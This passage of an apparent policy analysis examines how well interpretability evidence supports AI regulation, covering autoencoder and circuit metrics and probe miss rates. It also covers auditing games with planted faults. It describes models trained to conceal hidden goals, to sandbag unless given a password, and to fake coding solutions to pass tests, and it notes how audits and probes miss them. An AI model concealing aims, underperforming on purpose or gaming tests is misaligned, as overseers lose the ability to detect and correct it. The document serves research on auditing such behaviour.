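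All four results are correct, and a firm that can choose will report the first. It can also choose a layer that is easy to copy, or text on which the copy does well. An average doesn't show where the copy does badly. If the loss rises by 0.4 on average, the copy could be perfect on 95% of the text and raise the loss by 8 on the other 5%, which might all be computer code.

A firm could lower its fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by letting thousands of features be active at once, but nobody could then interpret the reconstruction. The FVU is therefore of little use unless the firm also reports the number of active features per fragment and the share of features whose labels someone has checked.

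A regulator could require the raw losses on texts it specifies, broken down by type of text, without deciding which measure is best. Anyone could then calculate the measures in the first three rows. The fourth requires records of smaller training runs, which only the developer has.

### Measured gaps and random baselines

In 2024, Anthropic reported that its autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations they reconstructed, which left up to 35% unexplained. About two-thirds of the 34 million features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a large sample of text.

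Later work has cast doubt on the part that autoencoders do explain. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, reports that two autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points often share fewer than half of their features. Rare features tend to recur less than common ones, which is a problem for safety work because it is often about rare behaviour. The survey also warns that an autoencoder with a better reconstruction score is not reliably more useful in practice.

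A feature can also miss cases that its label covers. In one example from the survey, a feature for words starting with S does not activate on "short", because a separate feature for that word activates instead. A reader who relied on the label would wrongly conclude that "short" does not start with S.

Larger dictionaries do not clearly solve the problem. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, cite a 2025 experiment in which about a third of the features in a larger autoencoder were absent from a smaller one trained on the same data. Someone who examined only the smaller autoencoder would not have known those features were missing.

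The scores also need a comparison with chance. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that automated labelling can find seemingly meaningful features even in a model with random weights, which has learned nothing.

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) first tested autoencoders on artificial activations built from known features. The autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the features. The researchers then compared ordinary autoencoders on real language models with versions in which they had set some parts to fixed random values. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability against 0.90 for the ordinary ones, and 0.73 against 0.72 in a test of editing the model's behaviour.

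A firm that reports an interpretability score of 0.90 tells the reader very little unless it also reports the random versions' 0.87. The comparison does not prove that autoencoder features are meaningless, because the random versions still learned their remaining parts.

### Circuits and the quarter of prompts

A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers believe is responsible for some behaviour, such as recalling a country's capital. They test it by switching parts of the model off and measuring *m*, which might be how strongly the model prefers the right answer to a wrong one. Two common measures are

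faithfulness = [m(C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

completeness = 1 − [m(M∖C) − m(∅)] / [m(M) − m(∅)]

where M is the whole model, C is the circuit with everything else switched off, M∖C is the model with only the circuit switched off, and ∅ has everything switched off. Researchers also use other definitions of completeness, so a disclosure has to include the formula.

Suppose the whole model scores 4.0, the circuit alone scores 3.4, the model without the circuit scores 2.4, and ∅ scores 0. Faithfulness is 85% but completeness is only 40%, because the circuit and the rest of the model can each produce most of the score alone. If the behaviour were giving instructions for making a poison, a developer that reported only the 85% might convince a regulator that switching off the circuit would remove the danger, even though the model would keep 60% of its original preference for the dangerous answer.

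The choice of metric *m* can also reverse a finding. Lan and colleagues describe a hypothetical hospital model that reads short patient descriptions and flags possible heart attacks. A study claims to have found the components responsible, and auditors check its data, baselines and main results and find no problems. But the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors measure the model's preference for "urgent" over "non-urgent", several of the components have no effect or a negative one.

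This can happen because a model spreads its probability over many words. If a component raises "urgent" from 20% to 30% and "non-urgent" from 10% to 15%, the probability of "urgent" rises by half, but it is still twice as likely as "non-urgent".

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) tested whether six published circuits preserved the model's behaviour, whether that behaviour was confined to the circuit, and whether the circuit contained anything unnecessary. Circuits built into a model by hand passed, while those discovered in trained models passed to varying degrees.

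Showing that a circuit is as small as possible also takes many experiments. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that move information between words, in seven language models with up to 7.6 billion parameters. Ruling out each head on its own as a sufficient explanation took about 1,000 experiments per model, and ruling out every pair took between 100,000 and 300,000. The largest set of pairs contained 165,600, which implies 576 heads and almost 32 million groups of three. A claim that "no simpler explanation exists" will therefore usually mean that the developer didn't find one.

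Circuit tracing is broader because it looks for any features that contributed to an answer, without choosing a behaviour first. In Anthropic's 2025 version, labelled features replace much of the computation in every layer. Barez and colleagues report that a small model run entirely on these replacements matched the original model's top prediction on only about 50% of prompts.

Yet a firm could truthfully claim an exact match with the original model's output. To analyse a single prompt, the method adds back whatever the features failed to reproduce and keeps the original model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier words each word draws on. The outputs therefore match by design. The resulting graph may contain large unexplained contributions, and it does not show why the model attended to some words and not others.

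In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic reported that its attribution graphs gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts it had tried on Claude 3.5 Haiku. The published examples came from the successes. "Satisfying" was the researchers' own judgement, and other prompts might have produced a different share. The figure is useful because few interpretability studies report how many attempts produced their examples. Without it, a reader of a dozen detailed case studies could assume the method usually works.

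### A probe's miss rate

A probe gives each input a score, and the developer chooses the score above which the probe raises an alarm. A lower threshold catches more real cases but raises more false alarms. The two error rates therefore have to appear together:

miss rate at α = P(score ≤ *t* | property present), with *t* set so that P(score > *t* | property absent) = α

The false alarm rate α is the share of harmless inputs that the probe flags. Developers often report AUROC instead, as Basu and colleagues did for their clinical probe. AUROC averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use.

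Suppose a probe that detects requests for help with cyberattacks has an AUROC of 98%, and its scores for harmful and harmless requests follow bell curves of equal width. The service using it handles a million requests a day, of which 100 are harmful.

| False alarm rate | False alarms a day | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100,000 | 5 of 100 |
| 1% | 10,000 | 28 of 100 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 57 of 100 |

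If the company's staff can review only 1,000 alarms a day, a probe with an AUROC of 98% misses more than half of the harmful requests. A regulator should therefore set the false alarm rate based on how many alarms the company can review.

A small test set also cannot show that a failure rate is low. A developer cannot measure a false alarm rate of 0.1% with 500 harmless examples, because that rate would produce only 0.5 false alarms on average. If the probe catches all 50 harmful examples in a test, its true miss rate could still be about 6%.

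### Two proposals from 2026

*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing*, a paper from ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, lists eight requirements for audits that examine a model's internals, covering four stages. First, experts in a field such as medicine define safe behaviour. Technical auditors then find and validate the relevant circuits. Next, someone translates the findings into the experts' language, with an estimate of how much of the behaviour the explanation covers. Finally, auditors check whether any correction lasts and has side effects.

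The paper concludes that current methods fail two of the eight requirements: finding circuits automatically at scale, and translating them faithfully with measured coverage. No developer could therefore comply with a law that required all eight today.

An example from *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) illustrates the translation requirement. A doctor asks why a system made a diagnosis and learns that it linked the patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, which is common at that age. The doctor knows that this assumption fails for the patient's group and can correct the system. For Barez, an explanation is good if it lets an expert notice that something is wrong.

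Without a coverage estimate, the doctor cannot tell whether the iron link accounts for 90% of the diagnosis or 20%. If it is 20%, correcting the link may change nothing, and the doctor may stop looking for the real cause. Barez's paper is a research plan, so it does not report whether the system works.

Lan and colleagues ask how anyone can trust an interpretability finding. They describe two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about how a network performed the same task. A third study found that each was partly right, and that their different methods had made direct comparison impossible.

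Their main proposal is a public platform where researchers continually review one another's findings, post failed replications and develop shared guidelines. A smaller part of the plan is to grade evidence with software that would record what each claim depends on, rate the support for it between 0 and 1, and convert some ratings into letter grades. If researchers later refuted an assumption, the software would mark down every claim that relied on it. When the random autoencoders scored almost as well as the ordinary ones, regulators could have used this to find every filing that relied on those scores.

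The demonstration by Lan and colleagues is less convincing. They used a language model to check a written explanation of a circuit against ten guidelines. The explanation met eight but failed to show that the result held across different random starting points, or that the researchers had explored ties when they removed components one by one. A firm could pass such a test by adding two well-written sentences, because the model checks only the document's claims and doesn't rerun any experiments. The auditors in the hospital example found the flaw only because they recalculated the results.

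Lan and colleagues recognise much of this. They treat the grades as suggestions for people to verify, warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and say nobody should rely on the system until it has been refined in practice. The agreement between these proposals is also weaker evidence than it might seem, because Fazl Barez co-wrote Lan's paper, the survey and the research plan.

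### A one-page disclosure

Barez and colleagues recommend that researchers report results on five dimensions: whether attributions match the effects of interventions, completeness, stability, causal validity and whether people can understand the explanation. They also want researchers to report failures and comparisons with baselines, even unfavourable ones. They admit that pass marks are somewhat arbitrary and that a full evaluation could take too many resources for large studies.

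A one-page summary is a more realistic legal minimum. The entries below are for an invented developer that wants to show its safety tests are valid. A chatbot that behaves well only when its activations represent a conversation as a test could pass every test and still be dangerous, so the developer has trained a probe to detect that representation.

| Item | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | The model represents fewer than 5% of our 2,000 safety prompts as tests. A higher share would refute this. |
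| Result | The probe flagged 92 prompts (4.6%). |
| Model examined | Version 4.2, layer 30 of 60. Customers use version 4.3, which had further training. |
| Fixed in advance | We filed the claim, measures and thresholds with the regulator a week before testing. |
| Probe errors | Miss rate 28% at a false alarm rate of 1%, measured on 400 obvious tests and 20,000 ordinary conversations. We used this threshold. |
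| Autoencoder | FVU 24% overall and 41% on computer code, with 90 active features per fragment. Loss 2.0 normally, 2.4 with the copy, 12 with activations removed. Equivalent to a model with 1% of the training computation. |
| Circuits | We traced 80 prompts and got a usable graph for 19. On new prompts, median faithfulness was 85% and completeness 40%. |
| Baselines | AUROC was 98% for the probe, 81% for a probe on a model with random weights, and 93% for a program that saw only the words. |
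| Stability | 46% of autoencoder features recurred in a second training run. |
| Tried and failed | Five probes at other layers missed over half of the obvious tests. We discarded two autoencoders because most of their features were inactive. Steering the model with an autoencoder feature had no effect. |
| Main assumption | The model uses the information that the probe reads. Suppressing it changed behaviour in 3 of 10 tasks. |
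| Not examined | Languages other than English; conversations longer than 20 messages. |
| Decision | We rewrote the 92 flagged prompts and repeated the safety tests. |

The developer's result appears to support its claim, since 4.6% is below 5%. But the probe misses some real cases and flags some false ones, and a reader can correct for both:

estimated share = (flagged share − false alarm rate) / (1 − miss rate − false alarm rate)

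This gives (0.046 − 0.01) / (1 − 0.28 − 0.01), or about 5.1%. The best estimate is slightly above the developer's limit, but the margin is too small to be sure that the true rate is. A disclosure that gave only the 4.6% and the AUROC would not have shown this.

The list of failures lets the reader allow for luck. If a developer tries 20 useless analyses, each with a 5% chance of producing an impressive result by accident, the chance that at least one will is 64%. Someone who sees only the successful analysis cannot know that it was one of 20. Filing the claim and the measures in advance helps for the same reason. *Same behavior, different mechanism* registered its claims and candidate circuits before the main experiments, which shows that this is practical, at least for small models.

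The row for the main assumption follows a proposal from Lin and Liu, who want researchers to list the assumptions behind any causal claim, test at least one, and say how the conclusion would change if it failed. In one study they cite, changing a model's activations in the expected direction altered its behaviour as predicted, but so did a change in an unrelated direction, so the first result did not show that the model used the expected direction. Lin and Liu found no dedicated section on such assumptions in any of 30 interpretability papers. However, their coders worked from titles and abstracts, so the full papers may discuss assumptions more than this suggests.

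A reader could not conclude from this page that the model is safe or that its safety tests are valid. The autoencoder fails to explain 24% of the variance at one layer, and a dangerous computation could be in that remainder or in one of the other 59 layers. The reader also could not assume that the results apply to the version customers use. *Same behavior, different mechanism* found that three related models recalled capital cities with at least 99.9% accuracy, but one needed two attention heads and the other two needed three. Further training might likewise change how version 4.3 represents a test.

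The reader would also have to trust the developer's figures. They would need access to the model to recalculate the FVU, and to the developer's experiment logs to tell whether it had left out failures it had reason to hide.

The probe's miss rate comes from prompts that were obviously tests, so it may be much higher for subtle tests. The page has no miss rate for the autoencoder or the circuit graphs because nobody knew beforehand what they should have found. A tester needs a model with a known fault to measure one.

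## Testing interpretability methods on planted faults

A tester can create the missing answer by planting a fault. The tester deliberately trains a fault into a model, an investigator who does not know what it is searches the model with a given set of tools, and the tester marks the investigator's findings against the truth. For the hiring software in the earlier examples, the test could run as follows:

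1. The tester takes a sound ranking model and trains copies of it on altered records, so that one copy marks down employment gaps, another marks down certain postcodes, and so on.
2. The tester checks that each fault is really there and that the copy otherwise ranks applicants normally.
3. The tester gives other copies a similar amount of harmless extra training, so that signs of retraining do not reveal which copies are faulty.
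4. The investigator receives all the copies in random order, with a fixed budget and a fixed set of tools.
5. For each copy, the investigator files a verdict (faulty or sound) and describes any fault.
6. The tester reveals the truth and counts the faults that the investigator missed and the sound copies that the investigator flagged.

The seller's forty-page report would fail this test because it would contain the same text for every copy. An investigator could use any method to pass the test.

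### From backdoor contests to auditing games

Security researchers developed this kind of test to catch sabotage. A trojan, or backdoor, is a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. For example, a model that reads road signs might misread any sign with a small red polygon on it. In 2019 IARPA, which funds research for the American intelligence agencies, announced a programme called TrojAI to detect trojans in finished models.

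Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, report that the programme's testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. Research teams sent their detection software to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, which ran it without internet access on models the teams had never seen. Many detectors depended on quirks of the models in a single round. One team's software did well in the fourth round but poorly on models from the second and third. False alarms were a constant problem, because sound models also make mistakes and the detectors flagged some of those mistakes as signs of trojans.

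Interpretability researchers borrowed the idea to find out whether their tools help people. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, put trojans into an image classifier and used nine tools to generate pictures of possible triggers. Online workers then tried to pick the real trigger from eight options. With the best tool, they were right 49% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing.

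*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up contest that included four trojans with secret triggers. One trojan sometimes made the network label a photograph as a salmon if it contained a chair. Two of the five entries identified all four triggers. Both used methods that compared the network with an untampered one, which an investigator looking for a natural fault would not normally have.

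In 2025 Anthropic extended the test from triggers to goals. Its researchers trained a language model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers during training, and then to conceal this aim. Four teams investigated the model without knowing what it concealed, and three of them discovered it, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues report in *AuditBench* (2026). One technique from this project was to have the model write the user's side of a conversation, because its training to conceal the aim applied to its own replies. Another was to have it continue raw text outside a conversation.

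The game used only one model and four teams, so it shows that such an audit can succeed but not how often it would. It also couldn't measure false alarms, because it included no sound models. The teams could not play again once they knew the answer.

### AuditBench

AuditBench replaces the human teams with an AI agent, which can start each investigation afresh. Sheshadri and colleagues, several of whom work at Anthropic, trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, to act as a fictitious assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers, and a third fakes solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the answers needed to pass the tests.

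The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained one set of models on conversations that demonstrated the behaviour and the other on 40,000 invented documents that described it. Many of the models then readily admitted the behaviour, so the researchers trained them not to. They used two methods for this too, and the harsher one included admissions as examples of what to avoid. Fourteen behaviours, two ways of planting them and two kinds of concealment training gave 56 models.

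The investigating agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target, the model under investigation, and in most set-ups it also had one extra tool. After a fixed amount of work it submitted ten guesses, and another model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. The researchers ran 16 investigations for each combination of target and tool, or 896 per tool.

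| What the agent had besides chat | Uses the target's activations? | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion, with a second model writing the openings | No | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's side, with a second model setting the scene | No | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the target's reply, with a second model's help | No | 51.6% |
| Nothing | No | 35.5% |
| Summaries of suspicious conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program | No | 30.9% |
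| Altering activations to make the target more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

In the best set-up, the second model wrote up to 100 varied openings and the target continued each one. This worked in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups of document-trained models, presumably because those models tended to reproduce their training documents. The overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on the models trained on conversations. Much of the best tool's lead came from how the researchers had planted the behaviours.

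Five of the tools read or altered activations. On models trained on documents and given the milder concealment training, these tools raised the agent's average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models given the harsher training, they lowered it by three to four percentage points. On the hardest group, which was trained on conversations and given the harsher concealment training, no tool of any kind beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points.

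Sparse autoencoders helped little on any group, but they made a large difference on one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. However, two tools that used no activations reached 15 of 16 on the same model. The researchers had also tuned their tools on 12 models, including this one, so even the autoencoder's 8 of 16 may be inflated.

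### Evidence that the agent did not use

Sheshadri and colleagues also checked, without using the agent, whether each tool's output contained evidence of the planted behaviour. Some tools that did well on this check did not help the agent, which the researchers call the "tool-to-agent gap".

In two-thirds of the runs that offered plain text completion, the agent never used it. When the agent could choose the first words of the target's reply, it often chose words that the target would probably have written anyway. The plain versions of the three best tools scored about 35%, no better than chat alone. They improved only when a second model chose the inputs, so the agent didn't have to come up with good ones.

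Other tools distracted the agent. After reading the Petri summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often as it did with chat alone, and it often used those questions to pursue false leads from the summaries. Altering the target's activations to make it more honest also distracted the agent, because the target often admitted to faults it did not have and the agent then investigated them.

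Even good evidence did not always lead the agent to the right hypothesis. For the model that faked programming solutions, the autoencoder turned up a feature labelled as the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Although this was close to the answer, the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code and did not check whether the model's solutions worked.

If a regulator had approved these tools based on their output, it would have approved some that didn't help this investigator or even made it worse. Regulators should therefore test the tools with the people or agents who will use them in real audits. A stronger agent might use the same evidence better, so regulators would need to update the results as agents improve.

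### Ten guesses and no sound models

AuditBench's scoring is lenient. The agent could submit ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any of them was right. If each successful run with the best tool contained one right guess, only about 6% of the guesses made with that tool were right. Some of the others may have described real oddities that the base model already had, but a regulator who received ten suspicions about every model would still not know which one to act on.

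Every model in AuditBench also had a planted behaviour, so the agent was never tested on a fault-free one. A score of this kind does not penalise false alarms. A regulator's test would need to include fault-free models and require a single verdict on each model.

In Taylor, Black and colleagues' *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a game led by the UK AI Security Institute, the investigators did have to recognize sound models as well as faulty ones. Sandbagging means deliberately underperforming on a test, which could hide a dangerous capability. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on certain tests unless the prompt contained a secret password or format. The other three were sound, though two had harmless quirks, such as using too many double negatives. A second team had to say which models were underperforming.

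| What the investigators could do | Underperforming models caught | Sound models wrongly flagged | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read transcripts, try prompts and use probes (160 person-hours) | 1 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 1 of 5 |
| Also retrain the models (80 more person-hours) | 1 of 2 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 5 |

Tossing a coin for each model would have produced 2.5 correct verdicts on average. In the first phase, the investigators wrote that only Cedar was fit for deployment, but Cedar was one of the two underperforming models. They were 95% confident that Yew, a sound model, was underperforming. Yew was a copy of the small model they were using as their trusted reference, with extra layers that did nothing.

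Without sound models in the test, a team that flagged every model would have got a perfect score. The investigators would have appeared to catch half of the underperforming models in both phases, so the retraining would have looked useless, although it enabled them to clear one sound model.

The investigators' deception probes did better than their verdicts. Cedar set off the probes strongly on many tasks, but double negatives also set them off, and the investigators did not trust the probes enough to act on them. As in AuditBench, the investigators had useful evidence but reached the wrong conclusion.

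These results may be unusually bad. The team that built the models was trying to fool the investigators. The rules also gave the investigators a reason to overstate their confidence, because they could win only by assigning at least 90% confidence to every underperforming model. In an easier trial game, whose sound models had no odd habits, the investigators caught one of two underperforming models and raised no false alarms. Taylor and colleagues say that ten models across the two games are too few for any statistical guarantee.

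### How many models a test needs

Suppose a regulator gives a firm 20 faulty models and the firm finds the fault in 17 of them, or 85%. If the firm's true detection rate is *p*, luck alone will move the result up or down. A standard way to allow for this is to keep every value of *p* for which 17 out of 20 would be an unsurprising result:

|17/20 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/20)

This holds for values of *p* from about 64% to 95%, so a firm that scored 85% might miss anywhere from one fault in twenty to more than one in three.

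A perfect score also leaves a lot of doubt. If the firm's true miss rate is *m*, its chance of finding all 20 faults is

(1 − m)²⁰

A method with a 14% miss rate still has about a 5% chance of finding all 20 faults, so finding them all does not rule out a miss rate of up to about 14%. The next table gives the highest miss rate consistent with various results, by the same 5% standard.

| Faulty models | Faults missed | Highest miss rate still plausible |
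|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 14% |
| 59 | 0 | 5% |
| 93 | 1 | 5% |
| 299 | 0 | 1% |

The same calculation applies to false alarms. A firm that clears all 20 sound models could still have a false alarm rate of 14%. To show that both error rates are below 5%, a firm would have to examine at least 118 models without making a mistake.

These calculations assume that every model contains a different, independently chosen fault. AuditBench has 56 models but only 14 behaviours, and the success rate depended heavily on the behaviour. With chat alone, the agent identified a model's excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but deference to users who are wrong in only 17 of 64. Running each investigation 16 times reduces the effect of luck on the results for those 14 behaviours, but it provides little evidence of how well the agent would identify a new, unknown fault, which is what concerns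 a regulator.

Large tests are much easier to build with small models. TrojAI produced 2,664 models for one round on classifying text sentiment, but only 24 for its first round on large language models, and 12 of those were for practice. The four best detectors separated faulty from sound models perfectly on the other 12. If half of those 12 had trojans, a detector with a perfect score could still have a true miss rate of up to 39%. Reese and colleagues tried the same detectors on 12 models whose trojans worked less reliably. The results varied widely, and the worst was close to random guessing.

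### Planted and natural faults

Even a large test measures only how well a method finds planted faults. Regulators care about unintended faults, which may be harder to find.

Testers usually plant a fault by briefly training a finished model on a narrow set of examples. Sheshadri and colleagues cite research showing that such training changes a small part of a model's activations in ways that people can read. An investigator might therefore detect traces of the planting that a natural fault would not have. Testers also tend to choose faults that work reliably, because they need to be sure the fault exists. For its first round on large language models, TrojAI accepted a trojan only if it worked more than 95% of the time.

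TrojAI's testers also found natural trojans, which models with no planted trojan had learned from accidental patterns in their training data. An image classifier might associate cows with grass, for instance, and fail to recognize a cow on a beach. Reese and colleagues consider natural trojans in language models generally harder to detect than planted ones. But some natural faults may be easier to detect. Taylor and colleagues note that a model that underperformed because of its own written reasoning might be easier to catch than theirs, since an investigator could read the reasoning.

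Casper, Yun and colleagues treat planted trojans as a basic sanity check, because not all real faults resemble them. This is a sensible way to interpret a good score. A method that finds 19 of 20 planted faults may still miss most natural ones, so a developer shouldn't be able to quote 95% as its chance of finding a real fault in its own model. A bad score is more informative, because if a method cannot find faults that are strong, narrow and certain to exist, a regulator has little reason to trust it when it finds no faults.

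Testers can make planted faults more realistic. They can recreate the conditions that cause a fault and let the model learn the fault from them. In the hiring example, they could train the model on past decisions that disadvantaged women returning from maternity leave, without instructing it to penalise career gaps. They can also mix faults of different strengths and plant them at different stages of training. Finally, they can reuse real mistakes. If a developer found and fixed a fault in an old model, a regulator could give the old version to investigators who had not heard about the fault. However, the developer would first have to be confident that it understood the fault, and this method only covers faults that somebody managed to find.

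### Who plants the faults, and how to keep them secret

A developer could easily plant faults in its own models, since it has the weights and the computers. But it would have a strong incentive to choose faults that its tools already detect. An auditor paid by the developer has a similar incentive, because a respectable score helps the auditor win more work.

It would be better for a public body, or a team it hires, to design the faults. That team should benefit when the investigators fail to find the faults, as the model-building team did in the UK game. For the largest models, the team would probably have to work inside the developer's systems, since developers are unlikely to let their weights be moved elsewhere. The developer's interpretability staff could then investigate without knowing what the team had planted. The model copies with planted faults would need to be strictly isolated,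 then deleted after the test, because a model trained to conceal something dangerous is itself a hazard.

A referee should confirm that each planted fault is real and that each supposedly sound model is sound. Taylor and colleagues required an underperforming model to score at least 10 percentage points higher with its password than without it. Sound models could not score more than five points below the models they came from. Without such rules, a team could win by planting a fault too small to matter or by including a "sound" model that it had accidentally damaged.

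Planted faults are easier to keep secret when testing software than when testing people. NIST never gave the teams its test models, partly because people might have solved the problem by inspecting them. It also kept a second secret set, to check whether teams were learning about the first by submitting repeatedly. Reese and colleagues found no sign of this, since the detectors they examined did not do significantly better on the first set than on the second. But interpretability audits often require people to inspect a model, and people cannot forget a fault once they know the answer, so each fault can be a fair test of a given team only once.

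Published benchmarks have the same problem. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models, training data and investigating agent, which helps researchers but makes AuditBench unsuitable as a legal test. A firm could tune its tools to the 14 behaviours, and the list might be in a newer AI investigator's training data. A regulator could publish each set of faults after using it, so that firms could practise, and then plant new kinds for the next test. It should also vary the proportion of faulty models and keep it secret. An investigator who knows that exactly 10 of 20 models are faulty can flag the 10 most suspicious without deciding whether each is suspicious enough to flag.

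## Access for independent researchers and auditors

Outsiders need access to a developer's model to plant faults in it or to recalculate the figures in the developer's disclosure. Different kinds of access allow different interpretability checks.

| Access | What the auditor can do | Interpretability checks this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only (black-box) | Send inputs and read outputs | Change one fact in an input and see whether the decision changes; test whether an explanation helps people predict decisions |
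| Output probabilities | Also see how likely the model made each possible next word | Recalculate the model's loss; detect shifts in preference too small to change the answer |
| Activations | Read the model's internal numbers as it runs | Measure a probe's miss rate; recalculate how much of the variance an autoencoder leaves unexplained |
| Weights (white-box) | Also switch parts off, alter activations and retrain | Test whether a circuit really produces a behaviour; retrain the model to bring out an ability it may be hiding |
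| Training data and internal documents | Read data, code, experiment logs and earlier test results | Trace a fault to its cause; count the analyses that failed |

Seeing a model's output probabilities can save auditors many queries. Suppose a model gives a forbidden one-word answer once in 100,000 tries. An auditor who sees the probabilities can read that figure from a single query, while one who sees only the answers would need about 300,000 queries for a 95% chance of seeing the word at least once.

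Documents and weights contain different information, so neither can replace the other. For the hiring model in the earlier examples, an auditor would need the records to see the past decisions that taught it to penalise career gaps, and the weights to tell what it had learned from them.

### Whether queries are enough

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors cannot audit a model rigorously if they can only query it. At the time, as far as the public knew, most outside auditors of the leading proprietary models had only query access.

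Auditors can't try every input, so they have to guess which ones matter. Suppose applicants can choose from 200 skills, and a hiring model rejects anyone who lists three particular ones together. If an auditor submits 1,000 invented applications with ten random skills each, the chance that even one contains all three is about 9%. Even then, the auditor could easily overlook a single odd rejection.

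Queries also cannot show which part of a system produced a response. If a chatbot refuses to explain how to make a poison, the model may have learned to refuse, or a separate filter may be blocking its answer. The difference matters if someone steals the model's weights, because the thief can run the model without the filter. Finally, a developer that knows the test cases can cheat on them, as Volkswagen did on emissions tests.

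*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that any audit needs at least the ability to query the system. Queries test the actual system, work on any kind of model and carry fewer risks than deeper access. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, but by this argument anyone who wants more access has to explain what it would add.

The evidence on whether deeper access helps auditors is mixed. The three best tools in AuditBench used no activations, but they did require access to write the user's side of a conversation or the start of the model's reply, which an ordinary chat service may not allow. In the British sandbagging game, most of the investigators' verdicts were wrong even with deep access.

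*Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) cites two results in favour of deeper access. In Anthropic's 2025 auditing game, the teams with interpretability tools clearly outperformed the team without access to the training data. But there was only one such team, so the gap could reflect its skill, or the value of training data rather than of activations. In the second result, probes, which require access to activations, caught 95–99% of deceptive responses with a false alarm rate of 1%, in scenarios designed to elicit concealment.

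Seth and Sankarapu's more basic argument is that if a model hides an aim whenever someone tests it, its test record will look the same as that of a model with no such aim, however many queries the auditor sends. They accept that behavioural tests are often good enough for questions such as demographic bias, and that mechanistic interpretability is too immature to settle the harder questions alone.

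Seth and Sankarapu use "audit gap" to mean the difference between the access that laws presume and the access that outsiders get, and they rate California's SB 53 among the worst cases. The rating assumes the law demands proof about a model's internals, although a developer can comply without providing any. They recognise this and set out to measure what outsiders can verify, not what satisfies the law.

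When auditors get access also matters. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that outside testers usually received only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Apollo, which tests models for deception, argues that such tests could not have caught the attack that OpenAI's agents carried out on the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A company may use a model internally for months before release, so an interpretability requirement that covers only released models would miss some of the models that most need it.

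### Giving access without losing the model

If someone copies a model's weights, they can run it without its safeguards, and the developer cannot get the copy back. Casper and colleagues describe a compromise they call "de facto white-box" access, in which auditors can run any analysis they like but cannot copy the weights. Developers can arrange this in three main ways, which they can combine.

The simplest arrangement is for auditors to work on the developer's premises, using its computers. They can follow up on surprises, read documents and question staff, and the weights never leave the building. But this takes many skilled people. The team that Apollo is sending to OpenAI has six members and will stay for four months, which is about 24 person-months for one assessment. Auditors also remember what they learn, so developers want confidentiality agreements and control over what the auditors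 publish. And auditors who depend on the developer for a desk, a login and introductions may find it awkward to challenge the developer.

A second way is to let auditors send analyses to the developer's servers and receive only the results. This can serve many universities at once, but the developer has to restrict what comes back. A probe's miss rate is a single number, but if one layer of a model has 10,000 activations of two bytes each, its activations for a million word fragments take up 20 gigabytes and could help a rival imitate the model. Interpretability research often starts with browsing, though, so a server that returns only agreed summaries is better for checking an existing claim than for finding unknown faults. The developer also sees every analysis, so it learns what the auditor is looking for, and the auditor has to trust that the server is running the right model.

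A secure enclave removes some of that trust. It is a protected part of a processor that encrypts the data it is working on, so that even the computer's owner should be unable to read it. An audit inside one could run like this:

1. The auditor and the developer agree on a program and on the results it may release.
2. The enclave loads the program, and the chip signs a digital fingerprint of it.
3. Both sides check the fingerprint. The developer then sends the weights and the auditor sends the test cases, each encrypted so that only the enclave can open them.
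4. The program runs the tests and releases the agreed results, along with a fingerprint of the weights it used.

The developer cannot prepare for the test cases because it never sees them, and the auditor never sees the weights. However, both sides need special hardware, engineers who can fit a very large model into it, and a program they agreed on in advance.

Enclaves can also fail. In 2025 academic researchers attached a cheap device to a server's memory and extracted secret keys from Intel and AMD enclaves. A developer that owns the machine would have the physical access needed to steal an auditor's test cases this way. The fingerprint also identifies only the weights that the program tested, and customers may be using different ones. An auditor could check for this by sending the same prompts to the public service, if that service reports output probabilities. Even with a secure enclave,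 auditors would still need to read the experiment logs and talk to the people who ran the experiments.

### Legal powers in late 2026

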